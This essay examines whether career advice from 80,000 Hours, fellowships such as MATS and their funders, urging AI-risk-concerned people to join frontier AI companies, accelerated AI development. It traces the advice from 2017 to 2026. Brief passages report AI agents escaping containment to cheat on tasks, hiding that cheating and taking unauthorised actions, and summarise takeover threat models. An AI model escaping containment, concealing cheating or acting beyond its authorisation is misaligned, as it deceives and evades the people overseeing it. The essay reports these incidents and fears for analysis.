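# Career advice that sends people worried about AI risk to frontier AI companies, and whether it sped up AI

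## The advice, the people who follow it and the question it raises

Since the 2010s, career advisers, training programmes and community norms have encouraged people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) to take jobs at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The advisers hoped these people would make the systems safer, or at least learn enough at the companies to be useful later. Critics say some of these recruits made AI more capable, and so brought the danger closer.

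The dispute intensified in autumn 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, published an open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), telling researchers that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing a dangerous race enough. A month later, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to the AI companies. Much of the career advice came out of this movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others.

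### The companies, and why people fear their products

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, also counted Meta as one in the 2024 revision of its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023).

People in the field often call these companies labs, which is slightly misleading. As Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out, they are businesses with profit motives and close ties to some of the richest corporations in the world. They used to be more like labs. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there had once been room for research with no obvious commercial use. From about 2022 the companies turned to selling products and tightened their rules on what staff could publish. So someone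 who joined OpenAI for safety reasons in 2018 took a rather different job from someone who joins today, even if the job title is the same.

Benton (2026) summarizes the fear in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. The companies are trying to build AI that can improve itself, and if they succeed, progress may go from fast to uncontrollable. The resulting systems could be much smarter than any human, with drives that differ from those of their overseers and abilities that nobody can contain. Meanwhile, competition pushes all the companies to spend too little on safety, because they have so much to lose by falling behind. Benton thinks humanity might permanently lose control of its future, or might not survive.

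*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had recently broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Incidents like these show that a developer can lose control of an agent for a while, but human extinction from such a loss of control is still a forecast.

Many people outside the companies take this forecast seriously, though. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A poll of researchers can't establish how large the risk is, but it does make the fear hard to dismiss as marketing.

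A person who believes this might join one of the companies partly because employees may get stronger models, more computing power, better information and better collaborators than outsiders. Bengio concedes the advantage in information and resources even while asking people to leave. The job can also build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that let a person do more good later. Another reason is the belief that somebody will do the job regardless. Benton describes former colleagues who feel stuck because they think they may be taking part in enormous harm, but that less conscientious people will take their places if they stop.

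The jobs are also prestigious and very well paid, so it is hard for outsiders to tell why people take them. People who work on AI mainly to reduce the risk of a catastrophe are usually called "safety-motivated", whether or not their work turns out to help.

### Who gives the advice, and who pays for it

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours at Oxford in 2011. It is named after the number of hours in a typical career (40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours), and it offers free guides, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In 2025 it narrowed its focus to advanced AI, arguing that most of the very best career options were now in that field.

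By early 2026 its advisers had spoken one-to-one with more than 7,500 people, and over 3,000 people said they had significantly changed their career plans because of the organisation. That self-reported figure covers every field it advises on, so it doesn't show how many went to AI companies. The organisation's published view of jobs at those companies is "it's complicated". Critics think its practice has been less cautious. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* includes the complaint that some of the lab jobs the organisation advertised had no focus on safety.

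Fellowships are the other main route. A fellowship, in this field, is a short funded programme that trains people for AI safety jobs, usually under a mentor. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* sets out the terms of a large one: 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with $1,250 a week, housing support, meals and a budget for computing. Since late 2021, 631 researchers have taken part. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, and its mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A fellow who hopes to work at one of those companies may thus spend the whole programme being useful to someone who already does. (Plenty of MATS fellows go elsewhere, for instance to government institutes, nonprofits and universities.)

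Many smaller programmes, such as the ERA and GovAI fellowships, are similar to MATS. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes for people outside the usual hiring channels, and most of them do not require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and also supports MATS. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes and that it began supporting AI safety in 2015.

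The organisation's capacity-building team works on bringing people into AI safety and training them. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a team member, the team has 11 staff and made over $150 million in grants in 2025. Not all of that money concerns AI. When Coefficient Giving changed its name, it explained that the team has always funded some work that cuts across other catastrophic risks.

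The essay's central argument is that spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a whole career to direct work nearly doubles your lifetime impact, far more than spending that time on direct work yourself. That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to harm. If the friend ends up speeding the arrival of dangerous systems, the recruiter has multiplied harm instead. The author acknowledges that capacity-building can do damage, but expects it to be very positive overall when done by thoughtful people who understand the field well.

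80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote to its guide that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't show that any grant was meant to help either company, but it is a reason to want a second opinion on the funder's views about them.

As a student at Cambridge, Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he was being too perfectionist about safety careers and put him in touch with people working on AI safety, some at labs. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead, including one at DeepMind. Anthropic then hired him, and he is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. His account is one of the testimonials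 in the capacity-building essay, whose author admits to cherry-picking them, so it shows what the advice can do for one person but not its usual effect.

### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work is work whose main purpose is to make AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. For example, a security engineer might protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. If the engineer succeeds, a powerful system is kept from thieves without being made more capable. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is.

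Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI systems more capable, or brings more capable ones sooner. The clearest case is research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. 80,000 Hours' impression is that building ever larger models on more data does the most to speed up AI development.

People who fear the outcome still do this work. Jacob Coxon did pretraining research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. In his resignation note, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff still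 at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

Other jobs are much harder to classify. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. A model with good character is presumably less likely to do something terrible, but it is probably also a better product, and selling it brings in money for training the next model.

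Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a precedent for this kind of double effect. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Many researchers regard the technique as a safety method because it helps developers control what a model does. 80,000 Hours says it has arguably also sped up the whole field, since a model that does what people want is far more useful.

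Part of the trouble is that safety work is defined by its purpose and capabilities work by its effect, so a single job can be both. The worker's sincerity doesn't settle which matters more.

Most jobs at a frontier company don't raise the puzzle. 80,000 Hours thinks that the overwhelming majority of roles there speed up AI progress, including sales, recruitment and fundraising, which help pay for research by making the company more successful. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a critic's reply to engineers considering such jobs, says that the leading labs spend most of their resources on making superintelligence work and much less on making it safe. An engineer who joins without a specific safety post will probably end up helping to make it work.

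### The acceleration claim

The charge against the career advice is a chain of cause and effect with five links.

1. Advisers, fellowships or peers encourage safety-motivated people to join frontier AI companies.
2. Some of those people take jobs there.
3. Some of those who take jobs do capabilities work, either from the start or after a change of role.
4. Without the encouragement, that work would not have happened, or would have happened later or less well.
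5. The extra work makes more capable AI arrive sooner.

If any of these is false, the claim fails. Finding one person who followed the advice and another who did capabilities work doesn't establish it. Nanda took advice, joined a frontier company, and might well have gone into finance otherwise, but his field is interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), which most people count as safety work. Coxon certainly did capabilities work, but his job description doesn't show whether any adviser or fellowship influenced his decision to join.

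People may take up capabilities work for the career capital, or because a company suggests it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies inviting applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other jobs instead. People may also move into capabilities work through value drift, in which their aims or beliefs change because of their surroundings and incentives rather than good arguments.

Working out what would have happened without the advice (the counterfactual) means asking whether this person would have joined anyway and, if not, whether somebody else would have done the same work. The second question is known as replaceability. If the company could have hired an equally good researcher the next day, the advice changed very little beyond who held the job.

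The size of the effect depends on all five links, because the quantities multiply. Let A be the number of people who receive the encouragement, j the share who join, c the share of joiners who do capabilities work, and d the share of that work that would not otherwise have happened. Let N be the number of capabilities researchers in the field. The last quantity is the research elasticity, e, which is the percentage by which research output rises when the number of researchers rises by one percent. Then, roughly:

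proportional rise in research output = e × (A × j × c × d) ÷ N

Wiblin (2026) says in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence, so this example sets N at 5,000. The other inputs are invented. If 1,000 people receive the encouragement, half of them join, a fifth of those who join do capabilities work, and half of that work would not have been done otherwise, the effect is equivalent to adding 50 researchers, or 1% of the field. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output rises by 0.5%. If AI progress were proportional to research output, ten years of progress would take about 18 days less.

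If j, c, d and e are all doubled, which is reasonable given how little anyone knows about them, output rises by 8% and the same progress finishes about nine months early. People who differ by a factor of two on each of these quantities can differ by a factor of sixteen on the answer, which helps explain why they talk past each other.

The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. One person with an important idea about pretraining could matter more than the other 49 combined, which would make the average misleading.

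Even if all five links hold, speeding up AI doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. The usual worry is that faster progress leaves less time for safety work. But 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that if research slows while the world's computing power keeps growing, progress might later come in a sudden and more dangerous burst. Any harm from acceleration also has to be weighed against whatever safety-motivated staff have achieved inside the companies.

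The chain covers people who took jobs, not the founding of new companies. The distinction matters most for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, partly because of differences over safety. A new frontier company brings in investors and puts pressure on its rivals, so it could affect the pace of AI far more than individual hires do. But career advice to a student or an engineer is a poor explanation for why such a company exists, so the effects of hiring and of founding companies need to be assessed separately.

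## What 80,000 Hours has told its readers

80,000 Hours has never given its readers blanket advice to join frontier AI companies or to avoid them, and its advice has changed considerably over time. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2018 and someone who joined in 2023 could both have followed it, but they would have read rather different guidance about which jobs were acceptable.

### Learn machine learning, then find a safety team

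In 2017, 80,000 Hours thought AI safety was short of technically skilled people. *Machine Learning PhDs*, a career review Richard Batty wrote for the organisation that June, recommends the degree to people with a quantitative background who want to do good. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Graduates could go into technical safety research or AI policy. If neither worked out, they could take a well-paid job in industry and give money away.

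Batty's review warns that software both highly intelligent and at odds with human interests could have catastrophic consequences. But it lists only downsides of the degree that fall on the student: the strain on mental health, the years it takes, and the chance that the job market gets crowded. It does not list the possibility that well-meaning graduates might speed up the development of such software.

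A month later, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei, who was one of OpenAI's first machine learning researchers and now runs Anthropic. According to the subtitle, the interview would include advice on how to train for a job developing AI at OpenAI or DeepMind. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start. Amodei recommended a doctorate in machine learning. He suggested that people test their fit by taking a model from a recent paper and seeing how quickly they could get it working. He thought that plenty of people already cared about safety and that the limiting factor was very strong machine learning talent.

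Amodei also said that OpenAI, as an institution, believed people had to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that a lab at the forefront would be better able to build safety into the final system. This argument became a standard reason for joining a lab.

In this 2017 conversation, the idea that safety work might speed up AI came up only as a reassurance. Wiblin asked whether the risks might be overblown, in which case worrying about them would just delay something incredibly useful. Amodei answered that the safety work was not an attempt to slow anything down, and that "if anything maybe it accelerates progress a little bit", though probably not by much.

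80,000 Hours later published more practical guidance. In March 2018 it released an interview with Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, which covered the company's application process. That November, *Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) described how Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a Stanford doctorate, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. Ziegler thought many others might be able to do the same.

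80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a companion guide, describes what Ziegler did in those six weeks. On Amodei's advice, Ziegler and a housemate studied deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They read 20 to 30 papers and wrote their own versions of a handful of the main algorithms, spending two to ten days on each. They tested each algorithm on very easy problems, then on Atari games. Ziegler was already a strong programmer and went straight onto OpenAI's safety team.

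But the guide also said that engineers who couldn't get a safety role yet might take another job that gave them relevant experience and move across later. It noted that industry labs had research engineering jobs unrelated to safety, though these would probably be harder to get than jobs on the safety teams. So by 2018 the organisation's advice included the idea of doing ordinary AI work first and safety work afterwards. In February 2022 80,000 Hours added a note saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater, and that they could enter the field with less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. The page now also links to a warning that working at a leading lab might cause harm.

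In *AI Safety researcher career review*, Todd (2021) was more restrictive about particular employers. Todd was confident only in recommending the policy, safety and security teams at OpenAI, and set much the same limits for DeepMind. Todd placed no such restriction on Anthropic, founded that year, describing it as an AI safety and research company and linking to its vacancies. The review also suggested that people who understood the safety problem could be useful on research teams with a different focus, especially if they rose into management. So even the most cautious of these early texts left some room for safety-motivated people to do capabilities work.

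### The review of June 2023

80,000 Hours published a review in June 2023 of jobs at leading AI labs, including jobs in communications and policy as well as research. The review is the most permissive statement of the advice.

80,000 Hours based much of its case for working at leading labs on career capital. It thought that, for people early in their careers, career capital was probably the biggest effect of such a job and generally mattered more than the direct impact of the work. It also thought new staff probably wouldn't have much impact, good or bad, so many roles that advanced AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and might even be beneficial.

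In the same review, the organisation judged that broadly advancing AI capabilities was "probably harmful". It therefore advised readers to avoid work on making the training of very large models more efficient, along with marketing, commercialisation and fundraising, unless they felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good. It guessed that it was still right to sometimes recommend roles that could do harm by advancing capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind.

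The argument that junior staff can do little seems weaker than it first looks. Junior staff get promoted, and the skills that make them more valuable to AI safety later also make them more valuable to their employer in the meantime. The plan works if they move to safety work after two years, but if they stay, the company has gained an experienced capabilities researcher, and the argument no longer applies.

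80,000 Hours knew that informed people disagreed about whether someone worried about AI should be open to roles that advance capabilities. It asked 22 people with a range of views, and its *Anonymous advice* collects the answers of the eleven who replied. One expert began by wishing that the labs would slow down, and another began by saying that nobody had a plan for stopping advanced AI from destroying the world. The answers show the spread of opinion, but because half the group didn't reply, they can't show which view was more common.

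One of the experts who favoured taking such roles noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. The expert argued that one more researcher would increase that number by only 1/6,000, which seems tiny compared with the good that a well-placed person could do for AI safety. 80,000 Hours still quotes this argument in a footnote, but cautions that people could use this kind of reasoning to justify unethical actions.

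The expert added that the argument did not apply to big actors such as major labs and funders. 80,000 Hours has advised thousands of people, so it is arguably more like a funder than a lone researcher. If its advice put 300 extra people into capabilities work (an invented figure), the same calculation would give 5%. Even if the calculation reassures one reader about one decision, it doesn't settle whether the organisation should give all its readers the same advice.

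The 2023 review described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety" and left readers to form their own views when choosing between them. When a commenter urged 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated because the choice of lab seemed so important, it replied that it had no confident view beyond what it had written.

This text lasted about a year. The version online in May 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, was almost word for word the same but mostly used "companies" instead of "labs". By then OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he had regained control and replaced the board. This version still listed OpenAI among the companies reasonably inclined towards safety.

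### The rewrite of August 2024

80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise the review. When it reposted the new version on 30 August, it said that events over the intervening year had made it more concerned about jobs at frontier companies. That spring several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, reportedly because the company had not given them the computing power it had publicly promised. It had also emerged that OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

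In the new text, 80,000 Hours advises readers, as a rule of thumb, to avoid a job if one of its main effects would be to speed up the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. It calls the rule "pretty reasonable" as long as nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but doesn't think it is always decisive.

Four kinds of work come out well:

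- technical safety research and engineering
- some governance research and advocacy
- designing company policies for releasing models safely
- information security

The organisation thinks people can reduce risk in these jobs even if their employer is making things worse overall. It advises readers to avoid nearly all other jobs at frontier AI companies. The 2023 warnings covered a few technical and a few commercial specialisms. The 2024 list includes research and engineering aimed at more powerful models generally, as well as product, design, communications, human resources, sales and operations.

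In the rewrite, 80,000 Hours still thinks that, for many people, the career capital from a frontier company is among the best they can get for work in AI safety, but it gives more caveats. High pay, and a pay structure that rewards staying, can keep people in a job after they think they should leave. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who owns shares in a company they have to judge. 80,000 Hours also worries about value drift, as it did in 2023.

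The organisation also considerably lowered its expectations about changing a company from inside, which had been half of the original promise. In 2023 the top of its review listed three advantages, one of which was the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security. In 2024 the organisation removed that advantage from the list and told readers that wanting to influence the company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job.

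Under the 2023 version, a graduate offered a junior capabilities job could reasonably have taken it for the learning alone. By 2024 the default was to decline and look for career capital elsewhere. A footnote leaves a little room for accepting, because the organisation thinks it too dogmatic to say that nobody may ever do something harmful as part of a plan to do more good.

The exception for trusted companies is much wider. Readers may take a role on the discouraged list if they trust a company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about it. The people most likely to apply to Anthropic for a non-safety job presumably already think well of the company, so the exception could cover most of them. 80,000 Hours recognizes part of this problem. It warns that a company's staff are selected for their belief in its decisions, and tells applicants to look for actions that require sacrifice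 rather than statements. It also asks those who join to keep friends outside the company, notice if their role changes, and stay ready to quit.

The version of the page online in September 2026 still describes the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and lists xAI only as a contender. The names of funders and government institutes have been updated, and one sentence about OpenAI's legal disputes now extends into 2025, but the assessments of the companies otherwise stop in 2024.

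The page also still says that very powerful AI could arrive "in the next few decades". By July 2026 the organisation's job board manager thought it quite plausible that it would arrive within five years. The difference affects the advice because career capital is worth more to people who have longer to use it. Spending three years learning at a company is a decent plan for someone who expects to apply the lessons for twenty years, but if the critical period comes within five years, the learning uses up most of the time available.

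### What a listing on the job board means

Readers can skip the review and go straight to the job board, where 80,000 Hours lists vacancies it has selected. Some of the jobs address a pressing problem directly, and others are listed because they build career capital. By listing a job, 80,000 Hours endorses the role, not the employer, and the board's managers are willing to list a good job at an organisation whose mission they dislike.

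Many users didn't understand this. Before September 2023, a critic polled the effective altruism community on Twitter. The critic explained that the board was not just a list of impactful jobs, that some jobs were there to build career capital, and that users couldn't tell which were which, then asked whether people had known this and whether it mattered. Of 140 respondents, 55% had not known and thought it important. The other three answers got about 15% each, so roughly 70% had not known.

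A Twitter poll worded by a critic could easily be inaccurate. But the misunderstanding had practical consequences. A user who thinks every listing is a high-impact job may take a job at a frontier company that was listed for career capital, and then do what the employer wants without realising that the point was to learn and move on.

The job board's managers first replied that they couldn't feasibly say how much each role was listed for impact and how much for career capital, since every role offered some of both. They then rewrote their explanation of why they list roles and planned to mark the organisations they rated most highly. In September 2023 the critic considered the problem mostly solved, but looked again in August 2026 and wrote that the board was once more misleading.

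Barnes, who leads the board, has said that the relevant cards have a "Career development" tag and that the explanation also appears in a menu that users often open. A separate site, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, goes further and lists each job's "routes to impact". Its 2026 listing for an OpenAI job investigating risks from self-improving AI includes both direct impact and career capital. Job boards can evidently label jobs this way, although applicants learn less from the labels when a job has both.

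### The dispute over OpenAI

Critics also objected to some of the jobs themselves. In May 2023 one critic wrote to 80,000 Hours about its listings at OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that the warning belonged in the job adverts because people would look at them without reading the long review. The organisation removed one engineering job that looked more focused on capabilities than it had at first. It kept others, such as prompt engineer, product research engineer and IT support.

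The critic went public in February 2024, and Benjamin Hilton, who had written the 2023 review, replied. Hilton said that working in a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such roles. This is about as clear as the evidence for the first link of the acceleration claim gets. 80,000 Hours knowingly encouraged some people who feared AI to take jobs at frontier companies that were not safety jobs. Hilton's reply doesn't show how many people took one, or how many of those jobs made AI more capable. (IT support presumably does so only at some remove.)

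That July, Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon (2024), argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the board should drop the whole company, not just particular jobs. Arnold wrote that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritise meaningful work on catastrophic risks. By then, two groups of safety staff had left the company, and some in the second group had said publicly that they no longer trusted it to behave responsibly.

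Arnold thought some people might do good at OpenAI if they arrived with a definite plan, kept their own judgement and could still cooperate with the company's leaders. But Arnold considered a public job board a poor way to find such people, because it reaches so many readers who know little about the company. Arnold was happy for 80,000 Hours to keep publishing long articles about the decision. Arnold would have preferred it to drop Anthropic's jobs too, but thought that case less clear.

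Conor Barnes replied that, since the previous month's news, the job board had listed only information security and direct safety roles at OpenAI, a small share of the company's vacancies. It had previously included jobs less closely related to safety. Barnes had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but still thought the remaining roles were worth filling because, for instance, even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models.

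Arnold largely did not contest the security jobs, and the two disagreed mainly about whether to believe OpenAI's descriptions of its safety jobs. OpenAI was advertising for a researcher in "Alignment Science", and Arnold thought there was a 60% chance that the job was really capabilities work described as safety. Barnes did not expect the team descriptions to be outright lies, but said that dropping a team from the job board would be justified if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or weakened its stated goal.

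I think most readers would side with Arnold on at least one point, that there was little reason to trust the job adverts of a company that had just broken a public promise to its safety team.

Outsiders could check Barnes's tests, which was an advantage, but a year is a long time to spend in a job that turns out to be mislabeled.

Another commenter asked who the OpenAI listings were for. Anyone qualified for a safety job there already knew about OpenAI, so the listings might mainly persuade people with doubts to apply, because they trust 80,000 Hours.

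80,000 Hours kept OpenAI jobs on its board but made the accompanying note sterner. In early July the note said that 80,000 Hours "recommended" specific positions there and pointed readers to "considerations" about working at a leading company. Over the following weeks Barnes changed "recommended" to "posted", replaced "considerations" with a link to "concerns about doing harm", and added a mention of worries about OpenAI's treatment of staff. 80,000 Hours also added the wording about harm to its notes on Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The restriction to security and direct safety roles was a response to OpenAI in particular, though, and that July a critic counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board.

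### The turn to AI since 2025

When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to advanced AI in 2025, its job board still covered a broader range of causes than its advice service. But in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* announced that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. The board's manager had found that year's AI progress faster than expected and thought the issue now needed everyone who could help.

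Junior jobs in those other fields, such as global health, stay on the board partly because the manager hopes that people who take them will pick up skills and habits of mind they can later use in AI safety work. The manager acknowledges that the board values these jobs differently from the employers who post them.

The new policy doesn't say which AI jobs people should take, and it doesn't fit well with the 2024 review. The manager answers the objection that some people are better suited to other causes by saying that every field needs operations, strategy and communications staff. But the review lists operations and communications among the frontier company jobs to avoid. Someone who read only the new policy might not know to look for such work at a nonprofit or a government institute instead.

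80,000 Hours also reports that about 88% of the board's users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on AI-related roles. These roles include jobs in government, research groups and nonprofits, so the figure doesn't measure how much of that interest is in frontier companies.

80,000 Hours now has separate advice for people already inside the companies. *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page that accompanies a video about OpenAI, begins by asking whether the reader works at a frontier company or expects to soon. It tells those who do that they have expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". The page gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo,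 a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

Leung and Kokotajlo are examples of what people can do after they leave a lab. They are better evidence for the old argument that time at a lab builds career capital than for the idea that staying there gives a person influence. The page also doesn't include a recommendation to join a company. 80,000 Hours' guidance on that decision is still the 2024 review, which ends with a link to current vacancies at frontier companies.

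The number of people who joined those companies because of this advice is much harder to establish. The closest thing to a published count comes from Todd, who wrote in 2021 that the organisation had advised over 100 people on careers in technical AI safety and that several already worked at leading centres such as OpenAI, DeepMind and academic groups in Montreal, Oxford and Berkeley. "Several" people across five institutions might mean only two or three at the companies, and the figure predates both the 2023 review and most of the industry's growth.

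## The case for taking a lab job and the case against

Whether the advice was good depends on arguments that people in the field have had in public for years, and the answer may differ from job to job. The number of people who followed the advice doesn't settle the question. A job on a lab's safety team is considerably easier to defend than a capabilities job taken to learn, so this section starts with safety jobs.

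### Reasons to join

Some safety research needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, which are mostly available only inside frontier companies. So some of this research won't happen unless safety-motivated people work there.

Even determined critics accept part of the case for taking a lab job. Joe Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), Rogero always answers no to software engineers considering lab jobs, but credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important safety studies and much of the world's interpretability research.

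The argument applies to only some safety research. Expert 6, one of the eleven people who answered 80,000 Hours' anonymous consultation, pointed out that much of this research, including theoretical work and interpretability, doesn't especially need more capable models. There are also many more places to do it outside the companies than there used to be. Often a project won't need a frontier model, so an applicant should probably ask whether theirs does.

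But research done outside the companies is only useful if they apply it. A commenter on Rogero's essay argued that applying it requires alignment researchers on the companies' own staff. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend it to pursue.) Rogero doubted this, and thought that if outsiders wrote a flawless manual for aligning AI, a company's capabilities staff could probably follow it, although some companies would cut corners. Rogero may be right about a finished manual, but nobody has one. Researchers have only partial methods, and it is hard to work out from outside a company which of them suit a particular model.

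Insiders also learn how the companies operate. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a lab's safety team listed being close to the action as the first reason in favour. People at a lab can see how it designs and releases its models, including the office politics involved, so they may make better predictions about what comes next.

Another argument is that a company should behave better if it employs more safety-motivated people, because its conduct depends partly on what its staff will put up with, and these employees will object to things that others would let pass. Expert 10 in the 80,000 Hours consultation called employees part of an organisation's "conscience". The expert advised spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well and the rest on speaking up, because criticism is taken far more seriously when it comes from a high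 performer.

Rogero thinks an employee who wants to steer a lab must reach a position of influence, keep their own outlook while doing so, push the whole organisation against its financial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the steps are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, about 6% of people would manage all four. Those are poor odds for one person, but a community would gain about six influential insiders for every hundred people who tried. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the other 94 did with their time.

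Rogero is almost as doubtful about joining a lab to sound the alarm. Junior staff may never see the evidence that matters. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. 80,000 Hours also expects that complaining internally or resigning will often make no difference. It adds that people who argue badly for caution can do harm, because their colleagues may conclude that the case for caution is weak.

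The most ambitious argument for joining is that helping the most careful company get ahead would lower the risk, even if superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, arrived sooner as a result. The argument assumes that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, and that a careful company with a comfortable lead would use part of that lead to slow down and check its systems. If the argument works, it justifies taking a job selling the company's products as well as one studying their safety.

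According to Nolan, Coxon said when he resigned that this theory kept Anthropic's staff "locked in a race to get there first". One problem is that several companies can believe it about themselves at once. Expert 3 in the consultation thought that if several teams all believed they could be trusted with dangerous systems, the outcome would depend on the most overoptimistic team.

It is also doubtful that a careful company would use its lead to slow down. Rogero argues that Anthropic would stop attracting investment if it fell behind, so it could not follow advice to delay for long. If that's right, a lead does little for safety. Against this, Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. But both were also reportedly working on more powerful models at the time, and OpenAI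 had begun training one of them in late August.

### Reasons to stay out

The main argument against joining a frontier company is that most jobs there speed up AI, so a person who takes one probably adds to the risk. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful. But as stated, it doesn't apply to people in jobs aimed at reducing risk.

Rogero thinks the great majority of safety work at the labs either enables the companies to keep building larger models without dealing with the hard problems or gives them an excuse to do so. For example, training models on human feedback made chatbots marketable. Even a test for dangerous abilities can give engineers a score to raise.

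Expert 6 argued that training a language model to do what people want makes it more useful but doesn't give the underlying model a much better understanding of the world, and the expert saw that understanding as a main source of the danger. This argument was stronger when the expert made it, in or before 2023, than it is now. The companies have since found that reinforcement learning after pretraining can make models much better at mathematics and programming, so work on later stages of training may also improve capabilities. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers the risk on balance, but says that people disagree strongly about which research does. An applicant therefore needs to know what the project involves as well as the name of the team.

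Another argument against taking a lab job is that no lab has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, that building it without such a plan is reckless, and so that nobody should help a company that is trying to do this.

People inside the companies largely accept the premise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's resignation by saying that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that nobody can yet reliably align such systems and that existing techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

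Carlsmith spent much of a year writing up the most promising plan he could think of, and he says it amounts to getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. People would have to rely on systems somewhat short of superintelligence to do a huge amount of safety research very quickly. They would have little experience with these systems and would find it increasingly hard to check their output, and some of the systems might be working against them. After the worst failures, they would have no chance to try again.

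The labs' lack of a plan doesn't by itself show that people shouldn't work at them. As a commenter on Rogero's essay pointed out, it is a reason for somebody to go and work on a plan. Rogero prefers to ask which company would notice that its efforts were failing and stop, and thinks every major lab fails that test. This is a better objection to taking a lab job, because it gives a reason to doubt that good research inside a company would change what the company builds.

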